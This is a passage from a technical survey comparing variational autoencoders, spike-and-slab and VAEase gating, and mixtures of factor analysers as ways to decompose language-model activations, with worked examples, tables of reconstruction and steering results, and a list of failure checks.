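To check this, Baker and Li compared the vSAE with a separately written Top-K autoencoder that had an explicit L2 penalty. Once they had matched details such as the decoder's initial scale and the initial weights, the two no longer differed significantly in reconstruction. When only some of these details were matched, the difference had been as large as 16.5 times the standard deviation across seeds. A researcher who had not matched them could easily have attributed that difference to the variational method.

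An L2 penalty doesn't encourage the organisation Baker and Li had hoped for and, if anything, favours duplicate latents. Suppose an activation has a component of size c along some direction. If one latent represents it, the penalty is proportional to c². If two latents with the same direction share it equally, the penalty is proportional to 2(c/2)², which is half as much.

The revision also casts doubt on the idea that dead latents caused the poor reconstruction. Across nine settings with fixed variance, the autoencoders that reconstructed better had more latents that were nearly dead. The vSAE's apparent advantage in removing spurious correlations is also uncertain. In one follow-up comparison, the vSAE had 1,474 live latents, so Baker and Li restricted the standard autoencoder to its 1,474 most used. The vSAE scored higher than the standard autoencoder on spurious correlations (0.102 vs.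 0.020), but lower on a related test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept (0.106 vs. 0.191).

### Noise before a Top-K cutoff

When Baker and Li turned sampling on, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Setting the KL term's weight to zero raised the share only to 0.351, recovering 3.9% of the drop, so the KL term caused little of it.

The main problem is that the vSAE adds noise before the Top-K step. This step keeps the 256 largest of 2,048 values, and in a trained standard autoencoder the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest was 0.0001. The smallest standard deviation that the vSAE's code permits is about 0.05. With independent noise of that size on both values, the larger one would stay ahead in only 50.06% of draws.

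The noise also affects the selection of latents whose means are far from the cutoff. Baker and Li examined in detail one model with an initial standard deviation of 0.22. If every mean were zero, noise of this size would put the cutoff at about 0.26, so a latent needs a mean well above that to be selected reliably. On average, 71% of the latents selected in a noisy pass were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero, so they were selected only because of the noise.

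Two noisy passes on the same token shared about 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. The average Jaccard overlap (latents selected in both passes as a share of those selected in either) was 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random selection. The decoder therefore has to reconstruct the same activation from a largely different set of atoms each time.

The table gives results for Top-K and JumpReLU at different initial noise levels.

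| Initial standard deviation | Top-K: variance explained | Top-K: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | – | 0.921 | – | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 0.771 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
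| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 203 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |

For Top-K and BatchTopK, reconstruction quality and overlap fall together as the noise increases. With JumpReLU, the set of selected latents is fairly stable at moderate noise levels, because each latent's selection depends only on its own value and threshold. At high noise levels, however, the number of active latents drifts from the training target of 256, with averages ranging from 122 to 331.

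The JumpReLU results also suggest that unstable selection is only part of the problem. Between standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.135, the overlap hardly changes, but the variance explained drops from 0.785 to 0.707. Noise also changes the strengths of the selected latents, which probably accounts for some of the loss in Top-K as well.

These experiments used one layer of one small language model, with one dictionary size and one target sparsity. Baker and Li describe the tests of different noise levels as exploratory because they designed them after seeing the first results. Values should crowd around the cutoff at least as severely in wider dictionaries, but nobody has yet measured the effect of this crowding there.

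### Posterior collapse

A VAE can also fail through posterior collapse, in which a latent's approximate posterior stays close to the prior for every input. Researchers often blame the KL term, because it is lowest when the two distributions match. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that the likelihood itself can favour collapse.

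They studied a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder and a standard normal prior. Take a direction along which the data have variance λ, and suppose that one latent has an atom of length a in that direction. If the noise variance is σ², the average log-likelihood depends on a through

−½ [log(a² + σ²) + λ/(a² + σ²)].

This is highest when a² = λ − σ². If λ is smaller than σ², no atom satisfies this equation and the best length is zero, because the model's noise variance already exceeds the variance in the data. With Gaussian latents, the activations in the earlier two-factor example have variances of 1.7 and 0.5 along their two principal directions. A model with the correct noise variance of 0.1 uses both directions. If we fix the noise variance at 1, a common default, the latent for the second direction collapses.

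Lucas and colleagues proved that the ELBO of the linear VAE adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood, and that the atoms at the ELBO's global maximum are scaled principal components. Avoiding posterior collapse alone would therefore not recover overlapping factors.

The noise variance can be hard to spot in a loss with a weight β. Dividing the vSAE loss by β shows that the noise variance is β/2. If the code averages the squared error over 4,096 coordinates instead of summing it, the noise variance becomes 2,048β. The same β can therefore cause widespread collapse in one implementation and none in another.

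Lucas and colleagues tested nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on digit images. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. They also reported the ELBO after adjusting the noise variance to suit the trained model.

| Noise variance | Collapsed latents | ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | −1,098 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27% | −1,018 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3% | −1,191 |
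| Fixed at 0.01 | 0% | −2,091 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 74% | −1,022 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 48% | −1,011 |
| Learned, starting at 0.1 | 29% | −1,025 |
| Learned, starting at 0.01 | 23% | −1,031 |

Very low noise prevented collapse but gave the worst models. Nearly half of the best model's latents collapsed, so some collapse may just remove latents the model doesn't need. In the linear case, learning the noise variance lets training escape collapsed solutions, but here the starting value still mattered, which suggests that nonlinear models have additional local optima.

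Rare factors are especially vulnerable to collapse. Suppose that a factor adds a vector of length 3 to one activation in a thousand, that the noise variance is 0.1 and that nothing else varies along the factor's direction. The factor raises the variance in that direction only from 0.100 to 0.109. The best linear VAE gives it an atom of length 0.09 and reconstructs about 8% of its contribution when it occurs. If we fix the noise variance 10% too high, at 0.11, the latent collapses completely.

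Standard remedies are a poor fit for such factors. One is to introduce the KL term gradually, but Lucas and colleagues found that latents typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed. Another is to stop penalising a latent when its KL term is below some floor. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a floor of 0.5 nats in a VAE that supplies vectors to a language model, because collapsed latents were passing pure noise to that model. For an on-off latent with a prior probability of 0.001, each activation where the latent is on adds 6.9 nats to the KL term. If the floor applies to the average over a batch, the latent could be on in about 7% of activations, 70 times its expected rate, before the penalty had any effect.

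### Why Gaussian latents do not switch off

A sparse code needs latents that are absent from most activations but important in a few. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* explains why an ordinary VAE is bad at this. When an activation doesn't need a latent, the KL term is lowest if the latent's posterior equals the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1. The decoder then multiplies random noise by the latent's atom. A smaller standard deviation would reduce the noise but raise the KL term. Setting the atom to zero would keep the noise out of the reconstruction, but the atom is the same for every activation, so the latent would become useless everywhere.

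Leaving out the factor that occurs once in a thousand activations adds 3²/(2 × 0.1) = 45 nats to the loss each time it occurs, or about 45 nats per thousand activations. If the factor is included with an atom of the correct length, 3, the best compromise between noise and KL adds ½ log 91 = 2.26 nats for every activation, or 2,260 nats per thousand. A shorter atom with a larger latent value reduces this to about 280 nats per thousand, which is still far more than the 45 nats added by leaving the factor out.

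A VAE tends to use the same latents for every input. Adding more layers to the decoder could help in principle, since some latents could then control which others affect the output. But a decoder flexible enough to do this can also overfit, and its latents no longer correspond to fixed directions in activation space.

### Spike-and-slab posteriors and relaxed gates

A spike-and-slab posterior, unlike a Gaussian one, lets a latent be exactly zero. For the rare factor, with a prior probability of 0.001, an absent latent adds 0.001 nats to the KL term and no noise to the reconstruction. When the factor occurs, switching the latent on adds 6.9 nats to the loss, and encoding its strength adds about 2.8 more, including the effect of the remaining noise. Over a thousand activations, the latent adds about 11 nats in total and removes 45, so using it lowers the loss.

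This posterior also separates uncertainty about whether a factor is present from uncertainty about how strong it is. To get a gradient through the on-off switch, Baker and Li suggest relaxed gates, which replace the switch with a smooth function of random noise. In the hard-concrete gate of Louizos, Welling and Kingma, one draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

g = clip(1.2 × sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + a)/T) − 0.1),

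where a is the encoder's output for the gate, T is a temperature and "clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A separate part of the encoder sets the strength, and the latent's value is their product. The stretching and clipping allow the gate to be exactly 0 or 1, and in between it has a useful gradient.

The relaxation changes the model by letting the gate take intermediate values that a real switch would never produce. With a typical temperature of 2/3 and *a* set for a probability of 0.1, the gate is fully closed in 65% of training draws, fully open in 2% and partly open in 33%. A lower temperature makes partly open draws rarer, but it also makes the gradients noisier.

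Activation probabilities can be uninformative even when the gradient problem is solved. Solomon and colleagues trained a spike-and-slab model to reconstruct medical scans from X-ray measurements. The model predicts activation probabilities for 4,096 latents from each set of measurements. These probabilities hardly changed from one scan to another, with an average standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.178 for the predicted means. Most were close to either 1 or 0.3. The model in effect used the same set of latents for every scan and distinguished scans by the strengths of those latents. Solomon and colleagues think this happened because they simplified an earlier method, which learned its prior from data and introduced the spike gradually.

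### VAEase

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* proposes a simpler change, called VAEase. It keeps the Gaussian posterior and standard normal prior but multiplies each sample by a gate before decoding:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) zᵢ.

An unused latent has s = 1, so its gate is zero and no noise reaches the decoder. A latent in use has a small s, so its value passes through almost unchanged. The gate adds no parameters to an ordinary VAE. In the rare-factor example, the latent's KL term is zero when the factor is absent and about 3 nats when it occurs.

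That figure is lower than the spike-and-slab model's because the VAEase loss leaves out the 6.9 nats needed to specify that this latent is on. The decoder receives s directly from the encoder, so information about which latents are active bypasses the sampling. The VAEase loss therefore looks like a bound on the log-likelihood of a generative model but isn't one. The paper describes the method as a way to obtain sparse codes, not as generative modelling.

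Its main theorem concerns data that lie on several smooth manifolds with dimensions r₁ to rₙ. It assumes at least r₁ + … + rₙ latents and an encoder and decoder whose outputs do not change too abruptly as their inputs change. As the noise variance approaches zero, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly and uses exactly rᵢ latents almost everywhere on the ith manifold. An ordinary VAE tends to use r₁ + … + rₙ latents for every input.

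A synthetic experiment with three four-dimensional subspaces showed this difference. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, while the ordinary VAE used 13 on each subspace, close to the 12 dimensions of all three combined. SAEs with an L1 penalty used between 8 and 11. Even a Top-K autoencoder with K = 4 used between 7 and 10 on each subspace, because different points activated different latents.

The theorem is less relevant to superposition. If there are 10 factors and any two can be active together, the activations lie on 45 planes whose dimensions total 90. The theorem then requires 90 latents, although a sparse code needs only 10. The theorem also fixes the number of active latents but not their directions. Rotating the latents within a subspace leaves their number unchanged, so the identifiability problem remains.

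The paper also tested VAEase on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used the fewest latents. It also did best on text embeddings. These are the most encouraging results so far for a sampled posterior on language-model data. However, the models had only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, whereas a typical SAE has many times more latents than dimensions. The experiment also did not test whether the latents were interpretable or matched factors that the network uses.

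### Computing the loss without samples

All these methods learn from a sample of activations, so they can miss factors that the sample doesn't contain. In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson describe a way to fit a VAE without running the network on any inputs. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center and was motivated by the problem of estimating the probability of rare events.

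The method starts with a description of the input distribution as a sum of independent latents plus Gaussian noise. It then works through the network one simple step at a time. Each step is a linear map plus a nonlinear function of a single projection:

f(x) = Ax + w ψ(u·Ax).

After each step, the method fits a new VAE to the resulting distribution and uses that VAE to describe the next step's input. The encoder's posterior for each latent depends on only a few projections of the activation. Christiano and colleagues prove that one can then calculate the VAE loss from the joint distributions of small groups of projections. A projection of independent latents is a sum of independent variables, so one can compute its distribution on a grid by adding the variables one at a time.

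The paper proves that this is possible but reports no experiments on a trained network, and the method would require a lot of computation. With 100 grid points and one projection per latent, the calculation for each pair of latents needs a table with a million entries, and 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs. A real network layer also requires as many steps as it has neurons, so errors would accumulate.

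The method also has the biases of other factorised posteriors. Christiano and colleagues give an example with two on-off factors whose directions are close together. The fitted VAE does not reproduce the starting description, even if that description is exact and the network step changes nothing. They point out that a model can have a low loss and still be badly wrong about rare events, so the method does not yet achieve its original aim.

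### Signs that a run has failed

The experiments and examples above suggest several checks for a VAE trained on activations:

- **Reconstruction is much worse than without sampling.** The comparison model should have the same initial weights, training settings and number of active latents, since differences in these can be larger than the effect of the method.
- **Repeated passes select different latents.** If a method selects K of m latents, random selection gives a Jaccard overlap of about K/(2m − K). An overlap near this value means that noise is choosing the latents.
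- **Sparsity is out of control.** The number of active latents may drift away from its target as the noise changes, as in JumpReLU. With a ReLU and a Gaussian posterior, the share of zeros may stay near 50% whatever the KL weight.
- **Every activation uses the same latents.** Activation probabilities or standard deviations that barely change between inputs indicate a fixed set of latents, even if their average looks sparse.
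- **A latent's KL term never rises above zero.** The 99% criterion of Lucas and colleagues would wrongly count a healthy latent for a rare factor as collapsed. The latent's highest KL value over a large sample is a better guide.
- **A latent is always on but contributes little.** Solomon and colleagues saw this when their settings did not enforce enough sparsity. Removing the latent and measuring the change in reconstruction will reveal it.
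- **The atoms match the principal components.** In a model with no more latents than dimensions, this suggests that the Gaussian prior and factorised posterior have determined the directions.

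## Fitting a mixture of Gaussians to activations

An SAE or a variational autoencoder describes every activation with the same dictionary, and with thousands of latents the posterior has to be approximated. A mixture model instead divides activation space into regions and assumes that each activation comes from one of them, which makes the posterior easy to compute. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) to activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each region in an MFA is a Gaussian with its own centre and its own small set of directions.

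### K-means and Gaussian mixtures

K-means is the simplest way to find regions. It starts with K points, the centroids, and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The code for an activation is a single number, the index of its centroid.

A Gaussian mixture turns this into a generative model. Component k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance Cₖ. The model picks a component with probability πₖ and draws the activation from that component's Gaussian, so the density is

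p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ).

The choice of component is the latent, and Bayes' rule gives its posterior. The posterior probability of component k is its responsibility for the activation:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ).

If all components have equal weights and share a spherical covariance whose variance shrinks to zero, every responsibility becomes 0 or 1 and the model reduces to K-means.

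The shape of a region can matter as much as its centre. If two equally common regions are centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), K-means assigns the activation (0.9, 0.3) from the earlier examples to the second region, whose centre is closer. A mixture of spherical Gaussians with variance 0.1 also favours the second region, giving it a responsibility of 0.88. But if the variance in both regions is 1.1 along the first coordinate and still 0.1 along the second, the responsibility of the first region rises from 0.12 to 0.84. This is because the activation's distance of 0.9 from the first centre along the first coordinate is now less than one standard deviation, while its distance of 0.7 from the second centre along the second coordinate is still more than two.

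### Why the covariance must be low-rank

A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). Shafran and colleagues used up to 32,000 components and 100 million activations, which leaves an average of about 3,100 activations per component. A covariance estimated from n activations has a rank of at most n − 1, so about 970 of the 4,096 directions would have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The Gaussian density requires the inverse of the covariance, which would not exist. Maximum likelihood would also favour this failure, because a component's density at its own activations grows without limit as the component flattens onto them.

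Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so 3,100 activations would be just enough for an invertible covariance estimate, but a very poor one. Even if the true variance were the same in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 2% to 350% of it. With 1,000 components, each would have about 100,000 activations, and a full covariance would be feasible for both models.

Factor analysis reduces the number of parameters by assuming that most of the variation in a region lies along a few directions. For an activation from component k,

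x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where z has a standard normal distribution, the columns of Wₖ (the loadings) are the region's directions, and ε is Gaussian noise with a diagonal covariance Ψ. The component's covariance is therefore

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

With ten loadings, a component in 4,096 dimensions has 45,056 parameters, including its centre. All components share Ψ, which is estimated from the whole dataset. Every covariance is invertible as long as the entries of Ψ are positive.

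Some evidence suggests that related activations differ along only a few directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, projected activations from the language model Mistral 7B onto principal components and found that the days of the week form a ring, as do the months. Moving an activation around its ring changed the model's probabilities for the names of days or months. However, these are only two concepts, both regular, so other regions of activation space may not be this simple.

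Within a component, the posterior over the local coordinates z is also Gaussian. Its mean is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ).

In the example, each region has one loading, (1, 0), and noise variance 0.1. For the first region, the formula gives 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, so the model represents the activation as that region's centre plus 0.82 times (1, 0). When a region has several loadings, only the subspace they span is meaningful, because of the rotation problem that affects all factor analysis.

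### An exact likelihood

The likelihood of an MFA with K components is a sum of K weighted Gaussian densities, each with a known formula, so we can compute log p(x), the responsibilities and the local coordinates exactly. The model needs no variational family or learned encoder, so there is no gap between the ELBO and log p(x). Expectation-maximisation, the classical fitting algorithm, can be seen as maximising the ELBO with q set to the exact posterior.

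The low rank also keeps the computation manageable. The inverse and determinant of Cₖ can be computed from those of Ψ, which is diagonal, and of I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ, which is a 10 × 10 matrix here. Most of the computation is dot products between the activation and eleven vectors per component. For 32,000 components in 4,096 dimensions, these take about 1.4 billion multiplications, about five times as many as the encoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents.

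If a fitted MFA gives the wrong factors, the cause must therefore be the model, the data or the optimisation. The model is the most doubtful of these. As *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out, a mixture assumes that exactly one component produced each activation, whereas under superposition an activation is a sum of several factors.

The components cover only the regions of activation space that appear in the training data, so the choice of data matters. Shafran and colleagues warn that the model may assign an unfamiliar activation to the nearest component even if none fits it well. The exact likelihood should help identify such activations, since they would usually have a lower density than most training activations.

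### Training on 100 million activations

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B (6 and 18) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 and 22), about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each layer, they fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components. The procedure was:

1. Run K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use the centroids as the initial centres.
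2. Give all components equal weights, draw the loadings at random from a standard normal distribution, and set Ψ to the identity matrix.
3. Adjust all the parameters together by gradient descent on the average of −log p(x), using batches from the full 100 million activations.

The likelihood has many local optima, so the starting point matters. With random initial centres, training took 38,880 steps to converge and often ended in a poor solution whose centres were all at similar distances from one another. Training took 26,136 steps when the initial centres were randomly chosen activations and 28,008 when they came from K-means. Initialising the centres with K-means led to a better likelihood and covered the data more evenly, but starting from random activations scales better because K-means is slow on large datasets.

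*Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for K-means that projects the activations onto 256 random perpendicular directions before clustering them. Averaging the original activations in each cluster then gives the centres in the original space.

Shafran and colleagues used rank 10 for every component, which they describe as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping training practical. The number of components had a clearer effect than the rank. In layer 6 of Gemma, going from 1,000 to 8,000 components reduced the reconstruction error by 18%, and going from 8,000 to 32,000 reduced it by another 11%.

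### Narrow and broad regions

Some regions were narrow, containing a particular word or pattern, such as "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, covering a theme such as film genres or emotions. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of regions, using 25 typical contexts for each. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of components. In Gemma the balance shifted towards narrow regions, but in Llama most were still broad with 32,000 components.

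To interpret the loadings, Shafran and colleagues compared the contexts with the highest and lowest values of each local coordinate. Variation was more often about meaning within broad regions, and more often about form, such as capitalisation or punctuation, within narrow ones. The labels for loadings are less certain than those for regions. Three people agreed perfectly on whether 29 regions were narrow or broad, but when people labelled 58 loadings, their average agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.29.

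Intervening on an activation by moving it towards the centre of the "National" region made the model more likely to predict words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". Moving it along one loading favoured "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and moving it along another favoured "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress".

A concept can also extend over several regions. A language model compared 670 components with their three nearest neighbours. Of these components, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Without knowing how often randomly chosen components share a theme, it is hard to judge how high these figures are.

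Kachko and colleagues used an MFA with 8,192 components to study how two vision-language models combine images and text. Images produce far more tokens than their captions and would have taken up most of the components, so the researchers sampled equal numbers of image and text activations from each image-caption pair. They counted a region as mixed if images and text each supplied more than 20% of its activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the number of mixed regions rose from 0 at layer 8 to 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which also inserts visual information into several early layers, the number was 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27.

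### Reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia and compared the MFAs with public SAEs.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
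| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

K-means with the same number of components had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA, so the local directions capture a good deal of structure. The paper says that the SAEs reconstructed better in every setting, but its figures show otherwise for Llama's layer 8 and for the largest MFA on Gemma's layer 18. The layer 8 result should not count for much, because even K-means with 1,000 centroids (error 0.007) beat the SAE there. This suggests a problem with that SAE or how it was applied.

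### Interpretability

An MFA reconstruction has two main parts, the centre of the region and the local offset Wₖẑₖ. An SAE reconstruction has one part for each active latent. Shafran and colleagues judged which parts were interpretable in 50 activations for each method. On average, the interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of all the parts for MFA and 29% for SAEs.

The two methods were evaluated differently, however. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if a language model judged its description on Neuronpedia, a public database, relevant to the context. The model's judgements agreed reasonably well with people's (kappa of 0.61). For an MFA's local offset, graduate students compared the activation with the ten nearest and ten farthest activations in the region's local coordinates. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation clearly shared a concept with its nearest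 neighbours and the farthest ones lacked it or showed it much more weakly. Only SAE latents could fail because of a bad description, since offsets did not have to match one.

Weighting by length may also favour MFA. The centre of a region includes the average of all activations, which carries no information about that particular region. If this average has length 10, the region's centre lies a further 3 away in a perpendicular direction, and the local offset has length 4, then the centre makes up 72% of the total length, mostly because of the average. An SAE normally puts the average in its constant term, which is not a latent. The result does show that MFA gives short descriptions whose parts people can often interpret, but the 96% and 29% are not measured on the same scale.

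### Locating variables that the model uses

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to test whether the regions correspond to variables in the model's computation. One is a version of RAVEL whose attributes are a city's continent, country and language. The other, MCQA, concerns the variable that encodes the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, desiderata-based masking (DBM) used labelled examples to select the relevant parts of each method's code. In the table, "DBM" means the same procedure without a learned code, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a stronger supervised method that learns its own subspace. The scores are accuracies in percent.

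| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
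| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every variable and was close to DAS on most RAVEL variables, but it was well behind DAS on MCQA. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues fitted small MFAs to the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large ones trained on the Pile. They tried 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so part of MFA's advantage over them may come from training on the benchmark's activations.

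Two further experiments tested how much the mixture itself contributed. On RAVEL, a single factor analyser, which has no separate regions, did as well as the MFA. On Gemma, the centres of the regions without the loadings also did about as well. Several simple descriptions of the activations are evidently good enough for these attributes. On MCQA, a single factor analyser reached only about 35% on both models. The centres alone reached 39% on Gemma, compared with 80% for the full MFA. The answer-position variable therefore needed both separate regions and variation within them.

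### Steering towards a centre

Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations. For an MFA, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards the centre of a region:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ.

To steer with SAEs, they used the standard method of adding a multiple of a latent's atom to the activations. They had the model continue the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. They scored each centre or latent at its best steering strength.

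On Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although MFA did poorly at layer 8. Both methods did worse than prompting the model to discuss the concept, and worse than ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled data. Using more components did not consistently help.

The form of the edit affected both methods' scores in a separate trial on Gemma's layer 18. MFA averaged 0.24 when the edit moved activations towards the centre, but only 0.12 when it added a multiple of the centre. SAEs did slightly better with addition, averaging 0.20 instead of 0.18. With each method's better edit, the averages were 0.24 for MFA and 0.20 for SAEs, a smaller difference than that between the medians in the main experiment.

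Kachko and colleagues found larger differences in vision-language models. In one test on LLaVA's layer 8, MFA scored 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an SAE designed for such models. People also rated 80 outputs, giving median scores of 1.64 for MFA, 1.43 for prompting and 0.31 for the SAE. Steering was less reliable in late layers.

In both studies, each method supplied its own target concepts, so MFA and the SAEs were tested on different ones. If MFA's themes are broader, they may be easier to express than the concepts of SAE latents. The experiments show that moving towards a region's centre usually produces text that matches the region's description, but not whether an MFA contains a region for a concept a researcher chose in advance.

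### An independent test

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (September 2026) tested methods on six concepts chosen in advance, each with many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each method, they drew random points from its representation of the concept, moved the model's activations towards those points, and examined the model's responses to ordinary instructions. The score is the harmonic mean of four ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, fluency, following the instruction and diversity of instances. A representation of "animals" that produced only dogs would therefore score badly.

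They trained new MFAs on the Pile, with 9,000 components and ranks from 1 to 16. For each concept, they chose the component whose average responsibility was most specific to examples of the concept. The table gives scores averaged over the six concepts, using the best rank for each. "Factor analysis" is a single factor analyser fitted directly to examples of the concept.

| Model | MFA | SAE | Factor analysis | Prompting |
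|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

MFA beat the SAEs on the two smaller models and lost to them on the two larger ones. The experiment's design suited MFA better, because it moved activations towards a point and the points for SAEs had no centre other than the origin. Appapogu and colleagues found that adding a suitable centre improved other methods considerably on every model. On Gemma 3 1B, even random points around the average of the concept's activations scored 1.39, about the same as MFA. On the other models, they scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so a good centre was not enough without the right directions.

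MFA's results on the larger models varied greatly between concepts. On Llama, it scored only 0.32 for days, compared with 1.40 for the SAE, but beat the SAE on days in the other three models. It also produced an average of 64 animals that were not in the concept's training examples, but only 4 new countries and 3 new vehicles.

Selecting a single component could explain much of this unevenness. Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept often spans several neighbouring regions, so the best component for "vehicles" might cover only one kind of vehicle or mainly represent something else. Sampling from a group of neighbouring components would test this explanation. If the scores on Llama and Gemma 3 27B remained low, the regions themselves would be a poor match for these concepts.

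## Where the mixture picture fails in high dimensions

The most serious problem with a mixture model is that it assumes a single region produced each activation, whereas superposition combines many factors in one activation. Other problems come from the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians, the fitting procedure, and factors that vary continuously.

### Many factors at once

When sparse coding uses a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian slab, as in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012), it is a mixture model with one component for every possible set of active latents. If we fix the set of active latents, the activation is a sum of Gaussian terms and is therefore Gaussian. Its covariance is that of a factor analyser whose loadings are the active atoms. *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (2021) uses the same idea to write sparse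 coding as a mixture.

With 64 of 16,384 latents active, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible active sets, so an MFA with 32,000 components cannot have a component for each. The sparse model can represent them all because the sets share atoms. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the sparse model's dictionary has 38 million entries. The centres and loadings of an MFA with 32,000 components of rank 10 have 811 million, because the MFA learns each region separately. The same counting problem limited the theorem about VAEase, which treats each combination of factors as a separate manifold.

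Each additional independent on-off factor doubles the number of combinations, so going from 1,000 to 32,000 components lets the mixture represent only five more factors. This may be why the extra components improved reconstruction only modestly.

Mixtures have particular trouble with new combinations of factors. Suppose two factors never occur together in the training data, and a mixture has learned two equally common spherical regions, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both factors are then on, the activation is (1, 1), which is equally far from both centres, so each region has a responsibility of 0.5. Under the mixture model, this means the activation came from one region or the other with equal probability, although both factors produced it. Shafran and colleagues weight each region's contribution by its responsibility, which here would give a reconstruction of (0.5, 0.5). A dictionary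 with the same two directions would reconstruct the activation exactly.

The best defence of MFA is that real text uses very few of the possible combinations of factors. A sample of 100 million activations contains at most 100 million combinations, and a few strong factors may determine roughly where each activation lies. The regions could then represent the strong factors, and the loadings could represent some of the weaker ones. This defence is reasonable when MFA is used to describe familiar text, but it does not cover new combinations.

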